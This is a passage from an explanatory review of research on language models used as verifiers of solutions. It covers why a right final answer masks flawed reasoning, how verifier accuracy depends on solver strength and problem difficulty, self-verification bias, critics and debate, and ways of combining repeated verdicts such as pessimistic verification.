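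On the controls, all nine models recognised at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. But GPT o1 caught only 25.2% of the VAIR solutions, GPT 5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best, 83.4%. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, so the mathematics was not too hard for them.

A language model wrote the wrong-answer solutions, so the models being tested might have recognized them by their style. To check this, Sun and colleagues made 240 more wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the original solutions. Five of the tested models still caught 89–99.6% of them.

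A group of 195 adults recruited in the United States caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers and 80.3% of those with wrong answers. These adults solved 80.8% of the problems themselves. A right answer seems to mislead people much less than it misleads most of the models. The human and model scores aren't directly comparable, however, because the people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them.

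The type of flaw made a great difference. Sun and colleagues give exact detection rates for three open models:

| Flaw | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 88% | 100% |
| Missing premise | 68% | 63% | 73% |
| Missing reasoning | 41% | 14% | 38% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 23% | 17% | 50% |

The nine larger models also caught most circular arguments. Many of them struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. People were close to chance on missing steps too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports the same difficulty in judging reasoning about images. Omissions were the hardest type of error for both the six models it tested and people.

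Verifiers may fill gaps in a solution's reasoning themselves, as they did in a logic puzzle from *LogicGraph* (2026). Under one of the puzzle's rules, a machine that is operational and has dispensers is controlled. A solver cited both facts about a machine and concluded that it was controlled, but left out the rule. The language models judging the solution accepted the step, while a formal checker rejected it.

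The flaws in VAIR's solutions may not all deserve a rejection. In one problem, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that 40 miles remained after the first stop, so the stops were 25 miles apart, and never mentions subtracting 15. A competent reader could fill this gap in a moment, so the verifier should accept the solution under Nie and colleagues' definition of an error. VAIR's grading instructions are stricter. They list logical leaps as significant errors and give a shuffled solution as an example of poor work. Some of the measured failures may therefore be disagreements about what the verifier should reject. This doesn't explain the failures on circular arguments, which contain no derivation to complete.

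### Why the right answer misleads the verifier

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways. First, they had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the verifiers' written reasoning. On many VAIR solutions, the verifier solved the problem itself and then checked whether the answers matched. It often missed the flaw completely, or noticed something odd and made up a justification for it.

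For example, in one problem Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, an equation the solution never states.

This analysis describes the failures but is weak evidence about their cause. The classifier agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time. For some models, its input was only a summary of the reasoning, and even full written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict.

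The second analysis used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues trained one to distinguish sound solutions that GPT-OSS-20B had accepted from unsound ones that it had rejected. The probe was 89% accurate on new examples of these two groups, but its accuracy fell below 50% on unsound solutions that the model had accepted. A related probe, applied throughout the model's reasoning on these wrongly accepted solutions, gave an estimated probability of validity that began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict.

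Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer gradually overrides the model's internal signal that the reasoning is bad. However, the model's verdict was correct in both training groups, so the probe could have learned to predict the verdict instead of whether the reasoning was valid. It would then misclassify the solutions the model wrongly accepted, which is what happened.

One probe trained on all three groups identified 84% of shuffled solutions as invalid, although GPT-OSS-20B itself rejected only 23% of them. This suggests that the model detected the disorder in many solutions that it accepted. Another probe trained on the same groups did little better than chance on the wrongly accepted solutions as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the first result.

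In the third analysis, an intervention, Sun and colleagues took unsound solutions that a model had accepted, added 1 to the final answer, and recorded the model's internal activity at the altered answer. They then had the model judge the original text with the recorded activity inserted at that point. The text still showed the right answer, but the model processed it as a wrong one. Across four open models, 52–86% of the acceptances became rejections, roughly as many as when they changed the answer in the text.

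This is the strongest of the three results, because the verdict changed when only the answer's representation did. It doesn't show that the models would have found the flaw if the right answer hadn't been there, since a solution with a wrong answer deserves rejection for that reason alone. In one published example, the only error listed in the model's output after the swap was a wrong coefficient in the answer, and the output still didn't mention that the derivation was empty.

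### Tests closer to real cancellation

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested cases closer to the tank problem by planting false numbers in 720 solutions with correct answers. They altered each solution in several ways. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the solution but not the answer. Another changed only the final answer, and a third replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared. The table shows how often three verifiers accepted each version.

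| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer, everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The false number in the middle of the solution made no measurable difference to any model's verdict. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly rejected wrong answers, but accepted them more often when the wrong number also appeared throughout the working. They seem to have relied heavily on whether the solution was internally consistent.

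In the tank problem, the equivalent of the middle edit would be "15 × 6 = 80, 240 − 90 = 150". The first equation is false, but the second uses the correct value, 90, so there is only one error and no other error cancels it. A lenient reader could call the error a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues also didn't check by hand whether later steps used each altered number, and none of the three verifiers was among the strongest models available. The result is still worrying, because a verifier that checked every line should have rejected at least some of these solutions.

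A small change to the method would produce true cancelling errors. Someone could take a correct solution and replace an intermediate result with the same wrong number everywhere it appears. For example, changing both 90s to 80 in the correct tank solution gives the version at the start of this section. None of these studies made that edit. The last row of the table suggests that it might be hard to catch, since the wrong number would be consistent throughout.

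The best evidence on errors that solvers made naturally comes from the 24 physics solutions. Without a reference answer, the eight verifiers flagged about half of these solutions on average, but they also flagged about a third of the flawless ones. Their balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers was 59%, not far above guessing.

### What might help

Warning the verifier that a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning does not solve the problem. Taşaltı and colleagues used a prompt from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that asks for errors "even if the final answer is correct". One of the VAIR prompts told the model to reject a solution with logical gaps even if its answer was right, and the open models still did much worse on VAIR than on the controls. Neither study compared prompts with and without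 the warning, so the warning may help a little.

The evidence is better for withholding the answer key from a verifier that judges reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues told their verifiers the correct answer, error detection rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers. It fell by 8 points on the 24 solutions with right answers, though the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3.

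They then gave seven of the verifiers a false key that matched each wrong solution's answer. Detection fell 39 points below the rate with no key. In 177 cases, a verifier had located the first error exactly without a key, but in 98 of them it accepted the same solution when given the false key. Strong verifiers were affected too, with Claude Fable 5's detection rate dropping from 83% to 19%. If a key exists, it is safer to check the final answer against it separately and leave the key out of the prompt that asks about the reasoning.

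Withholding the solver's own final answer is harder. Deleting "150 litres are left" achieves little while "240 − 80 = 150" is still there, and a capable verifier can work out the answer anyway. In the closest test, Yeadon and colleagues showed verifiers one step at a time and hid everything after it. Balanced accuracy over all the solutions was 61%, slightly worse than the 64% when verifiers saw whole solutions. This is weak evidence about the effect of hiding the answer alone, because the verifiers also judged every step separately, and wrongly flagging a single step was enough to reject a solution.

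Checking line by line would catch the errors in the tank example. Guo and colleagues built a tool that has a model judge each step separately, and it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for identifying unsound solutions from 76% to 83%. The starting score was only one point above the 75% that a verifier would get by rejecting everything on their 146 problems with a final answer.

A verifier has to check whether each line of a solution follows from earlier ones as well as whether it is true, because a bad argument can consist entirely of true lines. Every line of a shuffled solution may be correct, and a miracle step may state the right value of x without deriving it. Even models trained to judge reasoning can miss these flaws. Sun and colleagues tested four such models, including three step-checkers, and the models classified only 42–68% of the VAIR solutions correctly.

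The verifier also has to give a reason for its verdict. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined how o4-mini explained its verdicts on altered steps. When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" or was valid. Steps with words like "substitute" and "cancel" were especially common among these mistakes, and o4-mini did better on steps with concrete mathematical expressions. Plain arithmetic, as in the tank problem, may be one of the easier cases.

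One way to demand a reason is to ask for each step's premises, the earlier steps it depends on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models list these premises and then check the logic of each step against them alone. The models checked each step's calculations in isolation, using a separate prompt. This method identified errors more accurately, by 6–16 percentage points.

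In the tank solution, the second line uses the 80 from the first. A verifier that sees only "240 − 80 = 150" can't replace the 80 with the correct 90, so it has to notice that the result should be 160. If the solver had written 160, the subtraction would be correct but based on a false premise, which Mukherjee and colleagues call an *accumulation error*. In Henry's bike trip, a verifier looking for the source of the 25 miles would find that it doesn't follow from the 40 alone.

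The method depends on finding all the premises, because a sound step looks unsupported if any of its premises is missing. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises on grade-school problems and 90% on competition problems. Mukherjee and colleagues used models from 2024 and did not test solutions with planted cancelling errors. Long proofs would be harder, since a step may rely on a definition from several pages earlier or on a theorem that the solver never names.

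## Matching the verifier to the solver and the problem

The same verifier, with the same prompt, can catch most of one solver's mistakes and very few of another's. Zhou and colleagues studied how a verifier's error rates depend on the problem, the solver and the verifier's own ability to solve the problem. In their study, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

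The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models, so a lower rate means a harder problem.

### Hard problems and strong solvers

The share of correct solutions that verifiers accepted (the TPR) fell steadily from the easiest quarter of the problems to the hardest, while the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (the TNR) showed no consistent trend. This is likely because verifiers tend to compare a solution with their own answer, which is more often wrong when the problem is hard. A wrong answer leads them to reject correct solutions, but it seldom matches the answer in an incorrect solution, so it affects the TNR much less.

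In one of the hardest problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o rejected its solution, wrongly saying that Bob had to return the same ball Alice had moved, and gave the answer as 1/5, although even that reading would give 1/6.

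Mistakes like this are only part of the explanation, since most of the false rejections on hard problems didn't involve one.

Verifiers miss more errors when the solver is strong. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker solver, had to find the probability that two numbers, each drawn from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. A verifier can reject this solution without solving the problem, because the solution contradicts itself. A stronger solver is more likely to overlook a case at the start and reason consistently from there. When GPT-4.1-mini classified nearly 99,000 incorrect solutions, it found fewer contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing answers in the ones from stronger solvers.

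Differences in TNR can greatly affect how informative a verdict is. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by TPR/FPR. This multiplier is at most about 3 when the TNR is 68%, and at most about 1.2 when it is 17%.

This pairing may exaggerate the effect. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and models may more readily accept work that resembles their own. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute, since a strong solver makes few real mistakes, so a larger share of its recorded mistakes will be correct answers that the key marks wrong. But the trend held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. It also held for two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before judging, though these caught more errors on easier problems.

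Verifiers can catch strong solvers' mistakes if they are good enough themselves, as GPT-5 did on the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify.

With a verifier, a weak solver can also be nearly as accurate as a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Among the solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the gap was 2.5 points.

Nobody knows the success rate on a problem without an answer key, but the spread of a model's answers gives a rough idea of it. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B answer each problem eight times and calculated

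difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8,

where pⱼ is the share of attempts that gave answer j. The result is 0 if all eight answers agree, 1 if all eight differ, and 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. Sorting problems this way reproduced the main patterns. It needs short final answers that software can compare, so it doesn't work for proofs.

### When a better solver makes a better verifier

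Models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers, but how much better depends on how hard the problem is. The table gives approximate figures for mathematics from Zhou and colleagues.

| Average success rate on the problems | Verifiers compared | Their own success rates | Their balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | Both about 70% |
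| 40–50% (medium) | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Both nearly 100% | About 10 points apart |

Solving ability affects verification most clearly on medium problems, where its correlation with balanced accuracy was above 0.9. Even there, an increase in solve rate from 50% to 80% came with a gain of only five points in verification. On hard problems, even the better solver fails too often for its ability to help much. On easy problems, stronger and weaker solvers can both find the answer, and they differ in how well they notice subtle mistakes in someone else's work.

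A cheap verifier may therefore do as well as an expensive one on very hard or very easy problems, or when the solver is strong. Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched GPT-4o in those cases, but mainly because neither helped much. Filtering with either model improved accuracy by at most about 10 points.

Some verifiers did worse than guessing on hard logic questions with three possible answers. A verifier that always picks a wrong option and accepts only solutions that match it would reject every correct solution. When the solver is also wrong, both choose from the same two wrong options and agree half the time, so the verifier would catch only half the errors. Its balanced accuracy would be 25%. With ten options, they would agree one time in nine, and the balanced accuracy would be 44%.

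*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, across several benchmarks and model families. They were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and they missed small errors in nearly correct work. Explicit grading criteria made their judgments more accurate.

This result is worse than it may seem. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems that each have a single right answer, and its successes are unrelated to the solver's. If it accepted only answers that matched its own, at least 80% of its verdicts would be right. A verifier with accuracy below 80% would therefore be more accurate if it ignored the solver's reasoning and compared answers this way. The argument doesn't apply to proofs or programs.

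### Judging one's own work

A solver's own model is the most convenient verifier, and often the least useful. Lu and colleagues measured usefulness by verifier gain (precision minus the solver's accuracy). In terms of the base rate b,

gain = b(1 − b)(TPR − FPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

Keeping only the solutions a verifier accepts yields no gain in accuracy if it accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often. The gain also shrinks as the solver's accuracy approaches 100%. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones adds 25 percentage points for a solver that is right half the time, but only 6 for one that is right 90% of the time.

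Lu and colleagues tested 37 models as solvers on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Their main comparisons of verifiers used 21 of these models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. On average, verification helped least when models checked their own solutions, slightly more when they checked those of other models in their family, and most when they checked those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

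One explanation is that models are more likely to accept reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues converted solutions to numerical vectors and compared them across 108 pairs of models from different families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more incorrect solutions the verifier accepted and the smaller the gain from verification.

Another possibility is that reasoning models have already done much of the checking. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model checks its work while solving, the mistakes that remain are the ones it failed to notice, and it may well miss them again, while a different model might catch them. This is plausible, but counting phrases doesn't show whether the checks found anything, and the pattern comes from only four model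 families.

The comparison also confounds model family with solver strength. When a strong model verifies its own solutions, the solver is also strong, so its errors are harder to catch and its accuracy leaves less room for improvement. Many of the solvers it verifies from other families are weaker. The similarity result has a related weakness, since strong models may write similar solutions because they are often right. A cleaner test would compare equally able verifiers from several families on the same solutions.

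Still, choosing a verifier from another family is an easy precaution. It may be especially worthwhile for models with extensive reasoning training. This training made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own incorrect solutions, but better at judging solutions from other families.

An older experiment shows that a capable solver can strongly influence a verifier's judgment. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed models two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The best verifiers' accuracy was sometimes close to 100% when only the stronger solver's answer was correct, but often below 20% when only the weaker solver's was.

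Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more persuasively, and they could predict 70–75% of the judgements from stylistic features alone. But a problem that a strong model fails and a weak one solves is probably unusual, and the verifier may make the same mistake as the strong model. Either way, a user who trusted the verifier would discard many of the weaker solver's correct answers.

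### Error rates of newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models, with a weaker one judging a stronger one's answers to programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rates below are for verifiers that saw only the problem and the solver's answer. They are the published shares of errors divided by the shares of correct and incorrect answers.

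| Solver | Verifier | Task | Incorrect answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 36% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 40% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 32% | 21% |

All five verifiers accepted incorrect answers more often than they rejected correct ones. Each came from the same developer as its solver, which may have increased the false acceptances.

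When the solver could argue for its answer, Opus 4.5's false rejection rate as a verifier fell from 35% to 4%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 40% to 70%. The difference between TPR and FPR barely changed, so the argument made the verifier more lenient without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

An independent critic was more useful. When Opus 4.5, the verifier, read Opus 4.6's assessment of the answer, it rejected 1% of correct answers and accepted 49% of incorrect ones. Critics helped in three of the five pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the verifier at spotting wrong answers, and the verifier mostly repeated what the critic wrote. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checks in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference.

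### Signs of a false acceptance

Verifiers that wrongly accept a step often affirm it without testing it. In *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026), for example, o4-mini accepted an altered step by writing that it "directly follows". When it caught an altered step, it usually wrote that the step contradicted something earlier. Three models were also generous about missing steps, rating solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness even after Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each.

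Another sign is that the verifier tests the solution only in the solver's terms. On the ARC puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found this in 89–100% of false acceptances. In one case, Opus 4.6 described the answer as four quadrants built from copies and mirror images of the input. Opus 4.5 confirmed that the quadrants fitted this description and accepted the answer, even though 165 of its cells were wrong. Checking the description against the puzzle's third example would have shown it was false.

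The same thing happens with programs. In one problem, the solver's program must build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5 (3 for the root and 1 for each of two leaves), but the program also treated 3 and 4 as possible. The verifier ran the examples from the problem and one trivial case, ticked off a list of checks and accepted the program. After a critic pointed out the true minimum, the same verifier tried three nodes with an impossible total and found the error.

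A useful explanation from the verifier contains something the solution doesn't, such as a new test case or an independent calculation. If it only repeats the solver's own examples and claims, it gives little extra reason to trust the verifier's acceptance.

A verifier can also correctly reject a solution without doing the work that would justify the rejection. In the programming task, the reviewers classed 30–75% of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections as "lucky" for this reason, depending on the format. A verifier that rejected half of all solutions at random would catch half of the wrong ones, but it would reject half of the correct ones too. Its explanations would also mislead anyone who used them to repair a solution.

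Claude Opus alone made these classifications, and no one checked whether it agrees with humans. The large differences between verifiers are more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Signs of a false rejection

False rejections often come with a detailed argument. Elasky and colleagues found that the verifier had argued against the correct answer in 67–100% of these rejections. On ARC puzzles, it typically derived a slightly wrong rule and then rejected the answer for breaking it.

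A verifier can invent a bug in a correct program. In Python, an index of −1 refers to the last item in a list, so a program that uses −1 to mean "no neighbour" can overwrite the wrong value. Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program for this error, although the line just above the one it quoted prevented it. The model then traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong. Its prompt had told it to construct a counterexample, which may have encouraged it to make one up. An invented bug is often quicker to expose than an invented flaw in a proof, because a person can run the program.

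Longer solutions also give a verifier more chances to report an error where there is none. Mittal and Arike took 450 solutions in which human annotators had marked every step as correct and altered one step in each. They had models judge either that step or the whole solution, then repeated both tests on the original versions.

| Verifier | Altered steps accepted | Sound steps rejected | Altered solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected |
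|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 30% | 12% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 8% | 10% | 6% | 40% |

A typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each step, it would reject about three quarters of the sound solutions. It actually rejected fewer, but still enough to make its rejections of long solutions doubtful. The prompt for whole solutions also asked the model to locate an error, which may have encouraged it to find one, even though it could answer that there was none.

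Unfamiliar methods are another cause, as Mazdarani and Toxtli's algebra test showed.

Programs that models write to check solutions can be stricter still. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to judge any attempt at a given task. The 222 tasks included using software tools, handling customer requests and repairing code. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21–70% of the valid attempts and rejected 79–96% of the invalid ones. GPT-6-astra's programs did best overall, accepting 67% of the valid attempts and rejecting 95% of the invalid ones.

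Most of these false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt. In one retail task, a program had to recognise three office items by keyword, but its list left out headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid attempts. In a separate set of programs written by GPT-6-astra, about a third rejected every attempt, and these accounted for more than 93% of the false rejections. By a rough calculation, the others wrongly rejected only 2–4% of valid attempts.

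This failure differs from a prompted verifier's mistaken verdict because the model writes the program before it is given the attempts. The model must therefore anticipate every valid way of doing the task, and one unnecessary condition can reject all of them. Running the program on a known valid attempt would expose the worst cases. Yin and colleagues found that the models' own tests often missed these cases, either because no valid attempt had passed or because the test attempts happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition.

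### Do verifiers lean towards acceptance?

A verifier leans towards acceptance if it accepts incorrect solutions more often than it rejects correct ones. All five newer verifiers in the table of puzzles and programs lean this way, as does Qwen2.5-72B when it judges a strong solver's solutions. The weaker verifiers in Hard2Verify, which accepted nearly every step, are an extreme case.

Whether a language model leans towards accepting or rejecting depends on the model and on what it is checking. In the test by Mittal and Arike, GPT-4.1 leaned towards accepting single steps but rejecting whole solutions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned towards rejecting both. Unusual algebra and model-written checking programs also led to more false rejections than one would expect from the usual warning that verifiers are too lenient.

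The evidence suggests that verifiers tend to be too lenient when a capable solver writes a fluent solution that follows a familiar approach. They can be too strict when a valid solution departs from what they expect, or when they have to work through a hard problem on their own. Attempts at unsolved problems may combine all these conditions, so a test on routine work can underestimate both kinds of error.

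The safest way to choose a verifier is to compare several candidates, including at least one from another developer, on labelled solutions from the solver that will be used. Reporting TPR and FPR separately for easier and harder problems shows whether a verifier does much worse on the hard ones, which an overall score can obscure. If an expensive model does no better than a cheap one on the hard problems, the money is probably better spent on expert review.

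## Repeating, dividing and combining verdicts

The same verifier can accept a solution on one run and reject it on the next, because a language model generates text partly at random. Anyone who runs the verifier several times therefore needs a rule for combining the verdicts. *Majority voting* uses the more common verdict. A stricter rule rejects the solution if any run rejects it.

Suppose each run rejects an incorrect solution with probability 0.4 and a correct one with probability 0.05, independently of the other runs. A single run then has an FPR of 60% and a TPR of 95%. Under the strict rule with five runs, a solution passes only if all five accept it, so the FPR falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the TPR falls to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

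| Rule | TPR | FPR | Precision if 10% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Five runs, reject on any objection | 77% | 8% | 53% |
| Five runs, reject on two or more objections | 98% | 34% | 24% |
| Five runs, majority vote | 99.9% | 68% | 14% |

Majority voting makes the FPR worse here because it amplifies whichever verdict is more likely on a given solution, and each run is more likely to miss the flaw than to catch it. If each run caught the flaw with probability 0.7, a majority of five would lower the FPR from 30% to 16%. Rejecting on two objections is a useful compromise because it improves both rates compared with a single run.

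The strict rule suits a verifier that misses many flaws but rarely rejects correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in verifiers used for training and concluded that language-model judges mostly lean towards accepting. In one of these studies, most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong, which also supports the strict rule. But one reward model in the survey accepted only 2% of incorrect solutions and rejected 39% of correct ones. With two verifiers like that, it would be better to accept a solution if either accepts it. If their errors were independent, this would raise the TPR from 61% to 85% and the FPR only from 2% to 4%.

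### Flaws that every run misses

The assumption that runs are independent is too optimistic. Suppose 30% of the incorrect solutions contain a flaw that no run can detect, and each run rejects each of the other incorrect solutions with probability 0.4, as before. Five runs under the strict rule now have an FPR of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 35%. More runs can't bring the FPR below 30%, but they keep rejecting correct solutions. With ten runs, the FPR is still just over 30% and the TPR is down to 60%. If a tenth of the batch is correct, precision peaks at about 20% with six runs and then declines.

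Similarly, none of Gemini 3 Pro's 16 runs took a point off the proof with the off-by-one error for that mistake. Repetition also achieves little if the runs hardly differ. Ospanov and colleagues set their models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to only 0.1. When the models had the reference solution and marking scheme, the most common of 16 grades agreed with the experts only about 5% better than a single grade did.

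False rejections also cluster, which helps the strict rule. On a set of olympiad proofs, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct ones in a single check. If the checks were independent, all twelve would accept only 38% of the correct proofs, and a TPR that low would limit the balanced F1 to 55%. Huang and colleagues measured a balanced F1 of 87% with twelve checks, which requires a TPR of at least 77%, so the runs must have rejected many of the same correct proofs. Multiplying single-run rates can badly overestimate or underestimate the combined rate, so it is better to measure the combined rule on labelled solutions.

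### Pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues call the strict rule *pessimistic verification*. They compared it with majority voting on 300 solutions from IMO-GradingBench. As the number of runs grew, pessimistic verification steadily improved, while majority voting hardly changed. They then tried three ways of spending the runs:

- *Simple*: the model checks the whole proof several times with the same prompt.
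- *Vertical*: a program cuts the proof into chunks with a fixed maximum number of lines, and each run checks one chunk.
- *Progressive*: the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a round finds an error.

For a proof of 24 lines, the progressive scheme starts with one check of all 24. If that finds nothing, two checks cover 12 lines each, and if those find nothing, four checks cover six lines each. A sound proof gets all seven checks, but the first check may catch an obvious error. With n rounds, the scheme takes at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, and a minimum chunk size keeps the program from cutting the proof into fragments.

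A run that checks a chunk still receives the problem and the whole proof, so the model can look up earlier definitions and results. Every prompt also includes an instruction to accept work whose only faults are minor and easy to fix. This instruction matters more under the strict rule than for a single check, because a petty objection in one of seven checks is enough to reject a correct proof.

On all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, three progressive rounds changed GPT-5-mini's results as follows.

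| | TPR | FPR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 91.7% | about 34% | 76.8% |
| Progressive, three rounds | 85.0% | 18.4% | 83.3% |

If 10% of the solutions were correct, these rates would raise precision from 23% to 34%. Nearly every model Huang and colleagues tested improved in balanced F1. Weaker models gained more but also lost more of their TPR.

The progressive scheme generally gave better results for the tokens it used than repeated checks of the whole proof. One likely reason is that its runs differ in what they examine, so they are less likely to miss the same errors than runs that reread the same text with the same prompt. With GPT-5-mini, using extra tokens for either approach also improved results more than having the model reason for longer in a single check.

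### Were the false rejections really false?

Part of the lost TPR comes from mistakes in the labels. Huang and colleagues read the verifier's objections to proofs that human graders had given full marks but the progressive scheme had rejected.

| Verifier | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor error | Unwarranted objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
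| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Eight of Gemini 3 Pro's ten apparent false rejections were right, compared with one of 20 for the small Qwen model. Half of GPT-5-mini's were right. If that share holds for all its apparent false rejections, then of every 100 proofs labelled correct, it accepted 85, rightly rejected about 7 and wrongly rejected about 8, so its TPR would be about 92% instead of 85%.

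This correction probably goes a little too far. The researchers audited only proofs that the verifier had rejected, so they could find label mistakes that made the verifier look too strict but not ones that made it look too lenient. Some of the accepted proofs may contain errors that both the graders and the verifier missed. The researchers were also judging objections raised by their own method, and they counted some hard-to-fill gaps as serious errors.

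The difference between models is still large enough to be useful. When a strong verifier objects to a proof that experts have passed, someone should read the objection before counting it as a false rejection. With a weak verifier, most of the objections gathered under the strict rule will be bad.

Huang and colleagues also used the verdicts to improve solutions. Gemini 3 Pro wrote proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised each one until the verifier accepted it. It scored 13 points out of 42 without a verifier, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the progressive scheme. The sample is small, and most of the gain came from two problems. On another problem, the score fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of verification.

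### Arguing for every possible grade

Extra runs help more on close cases than on obvious ones. Ospanov and colleagues built this idea into *MABGrader*, which grades proofs from 0 to 7. A model writes a justification for each of the eight grades. The same model then rates how fair a grade and its justification are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program rescales this rating to between 0 and 1.

The method treats the choice of what to rate next as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to divide a limited number of plays between the best machine so far and the ones that might turn out to be better. MABGrader rates every grade once. After that, in round t, it picks the grade with the highest value of

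average rating + c√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has rated that grade. The second term is a bonus for grades with few ratings. Ospanov and colleagues set c to 0.25 and used 16 rounds.

Suppose that after the first eight rounds, grade 2 has a rating of 1, grade 3 has 0.75 and the others have 0.25. Grade 2 gets the ninth round. If it receives 0.75, its average drops to 0.875 and its bonus shrinks to 0.38, for a total of 1.25. Grade 3 has 0.75 plus a bonus of 0.54, or 1.29, so it gets the tenth round. The other grades have totals of only 0.79, so most of the remaining rounds go to deciding between grades 2 and 3.

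The next table compares MABGrader with the most common of 16 ordinary grades under the ProofGrader template, on the 48 proofs with planted errors. It shows agreement with the experts (quadratic weighted kappa) and, in brackets, the average over-grading.

| Model | Most common of 16 grades | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
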